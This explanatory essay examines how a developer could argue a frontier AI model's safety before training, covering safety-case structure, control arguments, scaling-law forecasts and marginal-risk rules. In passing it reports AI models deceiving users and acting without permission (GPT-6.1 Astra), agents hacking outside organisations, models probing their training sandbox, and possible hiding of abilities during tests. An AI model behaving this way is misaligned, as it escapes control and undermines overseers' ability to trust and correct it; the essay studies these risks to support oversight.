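# Arguing the Safety of a Frontier AI Model Before It Is Trained

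## What a safety case is, and what exists before training begins

Frontier AI models are general-purpose systems, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that match or exceed the most capable existing systems. A handful of companies make them in training runs that occupy thousands of specialised chips for months. Most public oversight has so far come late, when testers examine the finished model shortly before release. Several proposals would move some of that scrutiny earlier, to when only a plan exists. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes that developers first notify their government of a planned run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually wait for approval, as people who launch rockets already must. An international agency would align the national regimes. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, puts risk assessment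 first among five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). His proposal would let regulators block a model's training as well as its release, according to *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur).

A reviewer in such a scheme has to judge a planned model, the one that the proposed training run would produce. Nobody can question, attack or measure that model yet, so the developer can only argue about its safety. Safety engineers call the right kind of argument a safety case.

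### The parts of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal start of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The practice spread after a series of industrial accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), critics concluded that companies could follow every design rule without asking whether the whole system was safe.

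In a safety case for an aircraft propeller, the manufacturer might claim a specific outcome, that a bird striking the propeller in flight will not bring down the aircraft. The evidence might include birdstrike tests, data on the material and inspection records. The argument connects the evidence to the claim by explaining why a propeller that survived a few strikes on a test stand should survive the ones it meets in service. The stated setting gives the limits of the claim, such as the type of aircraft, the range of speeds and the weight of the bird. Outside those limits, the manufacturer has to make a new argument. Test results with no explanation of why they suffice are not a safety case, and neither is a checklist of good practice. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe.

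Buhl and colleagues fill in the same parts for an imaginary AI model that anyone with a free account can use. It has a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The claim is that the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million a year. The argument is that the model could not cause such an event even if it tried, because it falls short of a list of "red lines", each one a dangerous ability. The evidence consists of evaluation results, a report from outside attackers, consultation with experts on where the red lines belong, and a forecast of how much the model will improve after release. The setting includes an allowance for a year of better prompts and software, and for further training. Once improvements exceed the allowance, the developer must write a new case. Buhl and colleagues offer this only as an illustration and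 do not vouch for its soundness. The evaluations and the attackers' report both need an existing model, which is a problem for a reviewer of a planned one.

The definition of a safety case does not rule out making one before training. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) refers to safety "within a particular training or deployment context", and Buhl and colleagues say a safety case could inform the decision to begin a training run.

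### Four families of argument

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the arguments a developer could use into four types: inability, control, trustworthiness and deference. They wrote mainly about deployment, including use inside the company, and noted that others could adapt the framework to decisions on continuing training. With each type, the developer tries to show that the probability of a catastrophe stays under a threshold (for example, 0.1 per cent) for a set period of use.

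An inability argument holds that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. A red team, people assigned to attack the system, lists the ways a malicious user or the AI itself might cause one. The team then designs tasks so that a model that fails them could not carry out those strategies. A model can fail a task just because of a poor prompt, so the developer trains it specifically on the tasks and shows that it still fails. A reviewer could read the strategies and tasks before the run begins, but the developer needs a finished model to show the failures.

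In a control argument, the developer concedes that the system might do great harm if left alone, and relies on restrictions such as monitoring and isolation from the internet. A red team looks for the best strategy a hostile user or model could use against those restrictions, and tries it. Developers can do much of this work before the model exists, because they can build the restrictions first. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sealed environment where it trains new ones. These tests leave open whether the environment would hold a model stronger than those that took part.

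In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the system has the ability and opportunity to cause harm, but claims that it will reliably behave as intended. The developer has to observe the system's behaviour in a wide variety of circumstances and explain why that behaviour will persist after deployment, when conditions differ from those in testing and rare inputs occur. Clymer and colleagues also worry that a model might behave well while waiting for a good moment to misbehave, and they expect that ruling this out will take fundamental research advances. Before training, the developer can offer as evidence only its methods and the behaviour of earlier models.

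In a deference argument, the developer shows that certain AI advisors judge safety at least as reliably as human experts, then cites their verdict. The advisors may already exist, so a reviewer could check their record in advance. But they would be reading the same plan as the reviewer, and someone would first have to show that the advisors can be trusted.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely mostly on inability arguments at first, then move through control and trustworthiness towards deference as systems grow stronger. Before training, a reviewer can check more of a control argument than of the other three, because some of what it relies on already exists.

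### From the plan to the release

A frontier model starts as a plan that covers its size, data, training methods and training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) the run will use. Belfield gives about 2×10²¹ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-2 and 2×10²⁵ for GPT-4, a ten-thousandfold increase. A developer can state this figure before the run, and a run the size of GPT-4's needs a data centre too large to hide. Regulators have used compute as a stand-in for danger because, as Belfield notes, people often learn what a system can do only after training it. Before training, the reviewer has documents covering the intended compute and data, the security arrangements, the schedule of tests, and results from the company's earlier models.

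Developers next carry out proxy runs, which are smaller training runs used to forecast the result of a larger one. They first measure the loss. A language model learns by predicting text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the loss is its average error on text it did not see in training, so lower is better. Press reports more often give the perplexity, whose natural logarithm is the loss. A perplexity of 4 represents about the same uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely tokens, and it corresponds to a loss of ln 4, or roughly 1.39.

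When a developer trains a series of models, each with several times the compute of the one before, the loss tends to fall along a smooth curve. Researchers fit a formula, called a scaling law, to this curve. The developer can use it to estimate a model's loss before training it, which is probably the most precise prediction anyone can make about a planned model.

Perplexity also measures how well a model predicts text, while a reviewer wants to know about cyberattacks and pathogens. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it the company's "closest approximation of model IQ" and proposes using it, alongside other evaluations, to set capability thresholds, beyond which a developer would have to show that its safeguards suffice. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, OpenAI's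 chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that laboratories cannot easily compare their perplexity values and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published values because they come from its internal code.

Small training runs can also yield evidence about how models behave. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (RL) on hold. In RL, a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it according to a score. During the hold, the company used smaller-scale training and evaluations to study the models' behaviour and test its safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

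In pretraining, the next stage, the model learns to predict text and other data. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes it as the most expensive and time-consuming part of building a large language model. Anthropic has postponed the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 while its smaller-scale research continues, so in December 2026 that model is at about the stage a pre-training review would cover. The model itself can be examined only once pretraining is under way, when developers save copies of the partly trained model, called checkpoints. They can compare the checkpoints' loss with the forecast and run early tests on them.

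Post-training covers all later training of the same model, including fine-tuning on selected examples and RL. At this stage, testers can run full evaluations of what the model can do and how it behaves. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests showed more deception than in its predecessor and a habit of continuing without the user's permission. The blogger thezvi quotes the report at length in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

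Internal use comes next, when employees use the model in their work and the company records what it does. After release, outside testers and the public add their own experience, sometimes quickly. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* notes that users got round ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its launch. OpenAI says it now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. Training is part of the research stage, so neither review comes before it.

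### Why ask so early

The evidence improves at every step, which is a reason to wait, but a model can do harm well before its release.

One route is theft of the model's weights, the parameter values set by training, because anyone who copies that file has the model. Belfield (2024) cites a RAND study that sets out five levels of security and reports that no company had reached the third, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs or its own insiders. Companies have worked on the problem since. Anthropic gave the protection of its weights as one reason for its delay, and Mathur reports that its staff have repaired over 18,000 security flaws in the systems it uses internally.

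A company may also use a model before any outsider has seen it. Clymer and colleagues give automating AI research as an example of such internal deployment. A rule that applied only at release would not cover it.

Agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, have already reached systems outside their test environments. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the incidents disclosed in 2026. OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Anthropic searched 141,000 evaluation runs and found that its models had hacked three organisations. Google reported that its models had hacked three companies, and Meta reported one. Most of these incidents happened during security testing, which produces the evidence a reviewer would otherwise wait for.

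Refusing a finished model is also expensive. Belfield expects frontier runs to cost billions of dollars and later tens of billions, which the owner would have to write off if a regulator refused the model. The Centre for Future Generations also points to pressure from rivals, citing the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 after engineers had disabled an emergency brake for fear that the car would look overcautious. GPT-6.1 Astra is a partial counterexample, since OpenAI gave up a release after paying for the training. But the company kept the base model and hopes to use it for further RL runs.

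The Centre for Future Generations also argues that a sufficiently advanced model might recognise that it is being tested and hide what it can do. If so, a reviewer would gain less than it seems by waiting to test the trained model, but this does not improve the evidence available before training.

### The form without the practice

Feakins and two colleagues at York argue that AI safety cases have borrowed the form of safety engineering without its practice. In aviation or nuclear power, the developer starts the safety case at the beginning of development and maintains it until the system goes out of service. In their reading, AI developers build the system first and then declare it safe because nobody has found a fault. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and a birdstrike test is one step among many. The York researchers would like to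 see the equivalent decisions for AI, such as what a developer changed in pretraining to limit a model's knowledge of chemical and biological weapons, or whether managers weighed the risks of a new architecture whose reasoning people cannot read. Clymer and Buhl and their colleagues recommend safety cases partly because other industries have used them successfully. That success does not support the recommendation if AI developers adopt the name without the techniques.

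This is an argument for starting before training, but its authors object to a separate "pretraining safety case", an idea they find in a 2025 paper by Benjamin Hilton and colleagues at AISI. They think it would split a connected process into pieces. The objection seems right about a document that a regulator approves and files away. It applies less to the first version of a single case that the developer revises at every later stage, a practice that Buhl and colleagues describe in other industries.

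The comparison with aircraft is weaker in another respect, because nobody can work out a language model's abilities from its plan the way an engineer can calculate from a drawing how a propeller will bend. Feakins and colleagues expect many of their field's quantitative methods to work poorly for frontier AI. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines for RL training treat safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings its own complexity. AISI wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet build a full safety case for models much more advanced than those available at the time.

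A developer who argues for safety from the start must therefore do so without most of the evidence that published AI safety cases rely on. It can make four arguments. First, it can forecast from the planned compute and from proxy runs that the model will be too weak to cause a catastrophe. Second, it can argue that the model, however capable, will be no more dangerous than models already in use. Third, it can argue only that the training run itself will be safe, because containment and monitoring will hold throughout. Fourth, it can ask for conditional approval, with acceptance tests whose method and pass mark the reviewer sets in advance, and a declared plan that the developer may not change in any important way without new approval.

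## Forecasting that a model will be too weak to cause a catastrophe

A developer's simplest argument to a reviewer is that the planned model will lack the dangerous abilities needed to do great harm. If that is true, the reviewer need not worry about how the model will behave or whether the restrictions around it will hold. In 2024 AISI thought such arguments were enough for the models that existed then, which lacked the abilities needed for the most severe harms, such as an irreversible loss of human control. AISI was thinking of arguments based on tests of finished models, but before training a developer has to rely on a forecast instead.

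The forecast does not have to be precise, because only an upper bound matters. Suppose a developer expects its model to manage tasks that take a person 10 hours, and causing the harm in question would take a person 400. The forecast can be wrong by a factor of twenty without changing the decision. The reviewer would also be asking for numbers that the developer's engineers need anyway. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, point out that a company can usually train its largest model only once, so it has to settle the size and the amount of data beforehand. If the forecast is too low, the developer may find out from the first checkpoints, while there is still time to stop training.

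The argument has eight steps. The developer chooses a threat, finds tasks that represent it, and sets a capability threshold on those tasks. It forecasts the effective compute of the planned run, then the loss, then the model's performance on the tasks. Finally, it adds margins for error and compares the result with the threshold.

### Threat, tasks and threshold

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out the first steps of this argument for cyberattacks. It describes each threat by its actor, method and target. In its main example, a technical non-expert uses an AI system to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure, performing as well as a cybersecurity apprentice. Developers should start with the threats that demand the least skill, because a system that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

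Developers cannot test a model by letting it attack a real power grid, so they need substitute tasks. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player has to find a string of characters hidden inside a computer system. One set covers finding vulnerabilities and another covers exploiting them. Grading is easy because the player either finds the string or does not. The developer still has to show, through experiments or expert opinion, that a system that fails the exercises would also fail at a real attack.

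Evaluators set the threshold by measuring how non-experts and apprentices score using only internet search. The model must not raise a non-expert to the apprentice's level. Goemans and colleagues concede that volunteers in a study lack the motives and constraints of real attackers. They also worry that a developer under commercial pressure will choose tasks that its system does badly, and they suggest that outsiders validate the choice.

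Cyberattacks are only one danger, and each red line in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues would need its own tasks, threshold and forecast.

### With no model to test

Before the training run, the developer has everything in the template except the evidence at the bottom, which is a claim such as "the system did not score above the apprentice baseline on the vulnerability exercises". The developer must instead predict that the system *will* not score above that baseline. The prediction holds only if the run follows the declared plan, the proxy runs used the same methods as the planned run, and the trend across the proxies continues up to the planned size.

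Goemans and colleagues wrote for deployment decisions, though they expected safety cases to become useful for decisions about whether to start training. They use trends as minor supporting evidence. A developer that tracks the loss and task scores as a model family grows has some evidence against a sudden jump in ability that might let a model hide what it can do from its testers. Before training, the argument has to rest almost entirely on these trends.

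The template also requires testers to draw out everything a model can do, using better prompts, tools and fine-tuning, until no known approach would bring a large improvement. A forecaster has to do the same with the proxies, or the curve will start too low, and then add an elicitation margin for techniques not yet invented. Deliberate failure on tests is less of a concern for the forecaster than for the tester, because it takes some sophistication and the proxies are much weaker than the model they stand for.

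The example is out of date. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a frontier developer could hardly claim that its next model will be unable to raise a non-expert to the level of an apprentice. It would need to set a higher threshold and explain why the lower one no longer matters. A developer well behind the frontier could still use the template much as Goemans and colleagues wrote it.

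### Effective compute

The declared plan gives the training compute, but the same compute produces a more capable model in 2026 than in 2022 because developers have found better methods. Forecasters therefore multiply the training compute by the gain from better algorithms since a reference date and call the product effective compute. A run with ten times the compute of its predecessor and methods three times as efficient has thirty times the effective compute.

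One of these gains came from dividing compute differently between model size and training data. Until 2022, developers put most of any extra compute into bigger models. They followed a paper by Kaplan and colleagues, which advised that a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and data should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same amount of compute as Gopher, which had four times the parameters and about a fifth of the training tokens, and did better on a wide range of tests.

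*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) takes the lowest loss that the old recipe could reach with a given amount of compute, and calculates how much compute the new recipe needed to match it. At the scale of GPT-2, the old recipe needed 1.75 times as much compute as the new one. At the scale of PaLM, a much larger Google model, it needed 4 times as much.

This makes it hard for a developer to measure its own algorithmic gain before a big run. The obvious method is to train two small models, one with the old recipe and one with the new, and compare them. If the gain grows with scale, as it did here, this comparison will understate the gain in the big run, and the forecast will be too low.

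Estimates for the industry as a whole go much higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper from the research institute Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models on one capability scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks, then estimated how much less compute the same capability needs each year. The top of their range is a 50-fold reduction in one year. A developer presumably knows its own methods better than that, but a reviewer who has to take the developer's word for the figure has reason to consider a reduction as large as 50-fold.

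### Forecasting the loss

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and summarised the results in one formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from its limited training data. Both terms shrink as N and D grow, but ever more slowly. The best fit to their runs had E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

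For Chinchilla, the size penalty is about 0.08 and the data penalty about 0.16, which gives a loss of 1.94. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so using ten times as much compute and scaling N and D equally makes each about 3.2 times larger. The penalties fall to 0.06 and 0.12, and the loss to 1.86. Perplexity drops from about 6.9 to 6.5. The gain looks small because most of the loss is E, which no amount of compute removes.

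Other versions of the law leave out E, which greatly affects the forecast. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) compares the published fits. With Hoffmann's constants, the part of the loss above E falls as compute to the power −0.154, so a tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 per cent of it. Nearly all studies without an E term find that the whole loss falls as compute to the power −0.05. Starting from Chinchilla's loss of 1.94, that second rule gives 1.73 after a tenfold increase and 1.54 after a hundredfold one, which is below the floor of 1.69 in Hoffmann's fit. Both rules can describe small runs well and still give different predictions at the scale relevant to a reviewer. According to *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025), the fitted law also depends on the range of compute and on which runs the researcher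 includes.

Two of the methods Hoffmann and colleagues used roughly agree on how much text a one-billion-parameter model should be trained on (20 billion or 27 billion tokens). But for a trillion-parameter model, one method recommends 26.5 trillion tokens and the other 94.1 trillion. Hoffmann and colleagues also noticed that projections from very small models differ from those made with larger ones.

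Their main results have nevertheless lasted. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) re-examined the original data and found three sets of parameter counts, which disagreed by up to 15.2 per cent. The fitted law and the recommended ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter hardly changed.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio only minimizes loss for a fixed training budget. Developers often train a small model on far more text than the ratio suggests, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. By Hoffmann's formula, such a model has a higher loss than the same compute could have achieved at the ideal ratio. A forecast that assumes the ideal ratio therefore predicts too low a loss, which is the safer error. But the lower running cost also lets an attacker afford more attempts.

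The best-known forecast of loss is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a curve with a floor term to the losses of models that used the same training method and at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run started but used no partial results, so it could have given a reviewer the same number in advance. Outsiders cannot repeat the exercise because OpenAI did not publish the model's size, compute or data.

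### From loss to tasks

A loss of 1.86 is no use by itself to someone worried about power grids. OpenAI also tried to forecast something closer to an ability, GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It used models with at most 1/1,000 of the compute. For each model it took the logarithm of the pass rate on each problem, averaged these and reversed the sign, which gives a number that falls towards zero as the model improves. This number followed a power law in compute:

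−average(log pass rate) = α × C^−k

Here C is the training compute, and α and k are constants that OpenAI estimated from the small models. OpenAI registered its predictions before training ended, using only information available before training began. It had sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty, and the predictions were close for most of them. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than forecast.

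OpenAI left the 15 hardest problems out of those groups. It also limited the method to problems that every model in the series could solve at least once in many tries, because nobody can estimate a pass rate that is practically zero. An inability argument is largely about tasks that small models cannot do at all, so this limit excludes many of the cases a reviewer would ask about.

The company also named a task on which extrapolation failed. Hindsight Neglect tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds and ignore how it turned out. Earlier models did worse at it as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Anyone extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted that GPT-4 would score even lower. If the task had measured a dangerous capability, that forecast would have underestimated the danger.

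In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's formula on the Pythia family, a set of publicly downloadable models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They fitted the formula to the smaller models' results on school and competition mathematics problems, then checked its prediction for the largest model. On the school problems, forecasts were reliable only when the fit included a model with at least about 1/100 of the largest model's compute. Fits to smaller models alone gave larger errors and unstable constants.

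This is a much shorter extrapolation than OpenAI's 1/1,000. OpenAI had spent a large part of the GPT-4 project on making its training predictable, which may explain some of the gap, and it reported on only one benchmark. For a reviewer, 1/100 seems the better working rule until someone publishes a successful forecast from a smaller proxy. A proxy of that size is also affordable, since it should cost very roughly a hundredth as much as the full model.

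Schaeffer and colleagues also varied the number of attempts. With 10,000 attempts at each problem, the success rate depended more steeply on compute, and the proxies had to be closer to the target, at about 1/30 of its compute. A determined attacker would also try many times, and a forecast that assumes one attempt will be too low for an attacker who makes thousands. The threshold therefore has to state how many attempts it allows.

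The same paper has a promising idea for tasks that the proxies never complete. The researchers measured the probability a model gives to an existing correct solution. Even a weak model that could not produce the solution gives it some small probability. The relation between this probability and the pass rate stayed stable across about five orders of magnitude of compute, compared with about two for the formula based on compute. The resulting predictions were no more accurate overall, and a developer would first have to forecast this probability for the planned model. But it could make that forecast using a working exploit that none of its proxies can write.

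### From easy tests to hard ones

A developer can also predict a model's performance on difficult tasks from its performance on easier ones. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 public models on standard benchmarks. Three numbers per model accounted for about 97 per cent of the variation in scores, and the first, a rough measure of general ability, accounted for nearly 80 per cent. Within one family of models, this general ability rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Scores on harder tasks could then be predicted from the three numbers using an S-shaped curve.

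Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves on 47 weaker models and checked them on 30 stronger ones. The method worked on four tasks that other researchers had listed as emergent abilities, absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. They registered further predictions in May 2024, and these held up on new models released over the next four months, including the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They could also use results from models that scored clearly lower to predict how well GPT-4 and Claude 2 would do as agents.

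These results are the best support for the view that dangerous abilities grow out of ordinary ones at a steady rate. But the method starts from the new model's scores on the easy benchmarks, and a planned model has none. Predictions made directly from compute were much less accurate, because model families differ in how much ability they get from each FLOP. A developer would first have to forecast the easy scores from earlier models in the same family. If it has changed its methods since the last model, it would again have to guess its algorithmic gain.

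Some abilities do not follow the average. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked whether small models could predict which passages of training text a 12-billion-parameter model would memorise. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given 32 tokens of it, reproduced the next 32 exactly. A 70-million-parameter model identified only 19.7 per cent of the passages that the large one had memorised. A 6.9-billion-parameter model, more than half the size of the target, identified 79.5 per cent. When a small model had memorised a passage, the large one usually had too, but a developer needs assurance that the large model will not memorise what the small one did not. Biderman and colleagues advise against using smaller runs for this purpose. Memorisation is only a loose analogy for dangerous ability, but knowing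 a recipe for a pathogen is more like remembering a particular passage than having a general level of skill.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, concludes that overall loss is predictable before training, that individual abilities are less so, and that forecasting the abilities that matter for safety remains underdeveloped. It describes a method that fine-tunes small models on a target task so that the ability appears in them earlier than it otherwise would. Researchers can use the size of this shift to predict whether the ability will be present in models trained with up to four times more compute. Frontier developers often increase compute by more than that from one model to the next.

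### An invented run

An example with invented numbers shows how the steps fit together. A developer's current model can complete cyber tasks that would take a skilled person 2 hours. The reviewer has set the threshold at 40 hours. The planned run will use 10 times the compute, and the developer puts its algorithmic gain since the last model at 3, so effective compute rises 30-fold. The developer's proxy runs suggest that task length doubles with each threefold rise in effective compute. Thirty is a little more than 3 × 3 × 3, which makes about 3.1 doublings:

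2 hours × 2^(ln 30 / ln 3) ≈ 17 hours

The argument passes, and it still passes if the developer doubles the figure to 34 hours as a margin for forecasting error and later elicitation.

The reviewer can check this against the general trend. Ho and colleagues found that frontier models gained about 0.55 units a year on their scale, which they matched to the length of task a model can complete. One year's gain multiplies that length by about 7.6. If the two models are a year apart, 2 hours becomes 15, with a range of about 11 to 24 from the uncertainty in the yearly rate. The agreement is mildly reassuring, although their data come from general benchmarks, not cyberattacks.

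The reviewer then asks where the 3 came from and replaces it with 50, the top of Epoch's range for a year's algorithmic progress. The declared compute is unchanged, but effective compute now rises 500-fold and the forecast becomes about 101 hours.

| Algorithmic gain | Rise in effective compute | Forecast | With a twofold margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 30× | 17 hours | 34 hours |
| 7× | 70× | 29 hours | 58 hours |
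| 12× | 120× | 41 hours | 82 hours |
| 50× | 500× | 101 hours | 202 hours |

Without the margin, the argument fails once the gain exceeds about 11.5, but the margin lowers that limit to about 3.8, which is uncomfortably close to the developer's own estimate. The table's gain of 7 is roughly what the developer would get if it measured a gain of 3 on small models and that gain then grew with scale as much as the gain from Chinchilla's recipe did between GPT-2 and PaLM.

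The doubling rate matters as much as the gain. If task length doubled with each 2.2-fold rise in effective compute instead of each threefold rise, the forecast would reach 40 hours even with a gain of 3. The reviewer could tell little from the loss about which case applied. Hoffmann's law gives a loss of about 1.84 for the 30-fold rise and 1.78 for the 500-fold rise, starting from Chinchilla's 1.94 and treating effective compute as ordinary compute.

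More proxy runs would improve the estimates of both numbers, but only to a limited extent. By the developer's figures, a proxy trained with the new methods on 1/100 of the planned compute would manage tasks of a little under an hour. The longest task any of the developer's models has completed takes 2 hours, and the developer is asking the reviewer to trust that the same doubling rate holds up to 17 hours.

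## Arguing that a model will be no more dangerous than those already in use

A developer that cannot defend a forecast of 17 hours against a threshold of 40 may have an easier argument. It can argue that models about as capable as the planned one are already in use and no catastrophe has followed, so one more should add little risk. This added risk is usually called marginal risk. The developer then doesn't have to show where a dangerous level of ability begins. It only has to forecast that the planned model will be no more capable than a comparison model, which is a model already in use that the reviewer judges it against.

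People who favour this approach can point out that absolute thresholds rest on studies with volunteers, while real criminals have already been able to use the comparison model. They can also argue that blocking an equivalent model would not stop someone who can already get help with a cyberattack from an existing one, but would considerably hurt the developer and its honest customers.

The argument needs four things to be true:

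- The comparison model has proved tolerable in use.
- The planned model will not exceed it in any dangerous domain, whatever the two models' average scores.
- The developer has worked equally hard to draw out the abilities of both.
- The same sorts of people will have access to both, under similar safeguards.

The condition about domains matters because a developer can hold general ability steady and still add a lot of virology to the training data. The condition about elicitation is easy to break by accident. Users have had months to find the best prompts and tools for the comparison model, but the forecast for the planned model comes from small proxies that nobody has worked on for long. The forecast will therefore probably be too low by comparison.

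### Two rules that already use the comparison

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed version of the rule. Developers sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, has a category of "similarly safe or safer" models. A developer claims this status separately for each systemic risk, and every signatory has to consider at least four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

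The developer first needs a "safe reference model". This model must either have been on the market before the chapter came out or have passed a full risk assessment, with a report submitted to the AI Office, the European Commission's body for overseeing such models. The developer must know enough about the model's design, abilities, behaviour and safeguards, and have no other reason to think the risks unacceptable.

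The new model then has to meet three conditions. First, the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm in question. Second, its scores on all relevant lightweight benchmarks are equal to or below those of the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. Third, the developer knows of no difference between the models, for instance in architecture, propensities or safeguards, that could foreseeably raise the risk materially. The developer may disregard minor gains in ability that do not materially increase the risk, but it has to leave a margin for uncertainty.

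The developer of a model with this status need not commission independent evaluations before release, give outside evaluators free access afterwards, or publish a summary of its report. It still has to run its own tests, install safeguards and justify the status to the AI Office. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, uses the example of a company that trains three sizes of Claude (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) at once. If the company can show that Opus, the largest, is safe, and it puts similar safeguards on Sonnet, it can rely on what it showed for Opus to argue that Sonnet is safe too.

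A planned model has no benchmark scores, so it cannot meet the benchmark condition. To use the rule, a reviewer would have to accept forecast scores and check them after training. More would also be at stake, because Samwald and colleagues offer a lighter procedure, while the developer here wants permission to train.

OpenAI's version is very different. Its *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) covers the case where a rival releases a system with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that this would raise the risk in the world whatever it did with its own models, so its own safeguards would achieve less. It may then lower them on three conditions: it must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, it must announce the change publicly, and it must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to prove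 it. In its later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for European and Californian law, OpenAI says it will continue to use and develop the older framework.

The European rule compares a new model with one that somebody has judged acceptable, or at least has no reason to think unacceptable, whereas OpenAI's clause compares it with a model that OpenAI regards as badly protected. OpenAI's argument is only that the harm has become possible anyway, and a reviewer who accepts it no longer asks whether the existing risk is tolerable.

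European officials seem wary of the second kind of reasoning. At a meeting with signatories on 17 July 2026, the AI Office said that developers should use marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). The Office's report of 3 August attached strict requirements on evidence and procedure to their use, according to the German trade article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (Digital Magazin, 2026).

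### Which developers could use it

A company that leads the field and intends to keep its lead cannot use this argument for its next flagship model, because it is building that model to be more capable than any already in use. It could use the argument for a smaller or cheaper model in the same family.

Developers further behind the frontier can make this argument more easily. At the rate Ho and colleagues measured, the length of task that frontier models can complete grows about 2.8-fold in six months. If the leading developers' models from six months ago can complete 10-hour tasks, their current ones can complete tasks of about 28 hours. A developer planning another 10-hour model can therefore cite many existing models that handle tasks at least that long.

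The European rule requires a developer to have good visibility into the reference model. Samwald and colleagues assume a developer has this only if it built the model or has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the parameters. A rival's model available only through a paid interface will not normally qualify, so in practice a developer would compare with its own earlier models.

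A licensing body could also accept open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, as the basis for comparison. If the best open-weight model trails the frontier by six months, only a developer more than six months behind could make the argument. A shorter lag would let more developers make the argument. The company that released the best open-weight model could not use that model to justify a stronger successor. Because training takes months, a developer may want to compare its plan with the models it expects to be in use when training finishes. Those models are as hypothetical as its own, so the reviewer should compare the plan with the models already in use on the day of approval.

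Suppose a reviewer scores general ability on an index, as Ho and colleagues did, but with an invented scale. The comparison model stands at 158. The developer forecasts 156 for its planned model, with a standard error of 3 points, so about two forecasts in three of this quality land within 3 points of the result. The planned model is expected to be weaker, but the gap is only two-thirds of a standard error:

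(158 − 156) / 3 ≈ 0.67

If forecasting errors follow the normal distribution, there is about one chance in four that the model will exceed 158.

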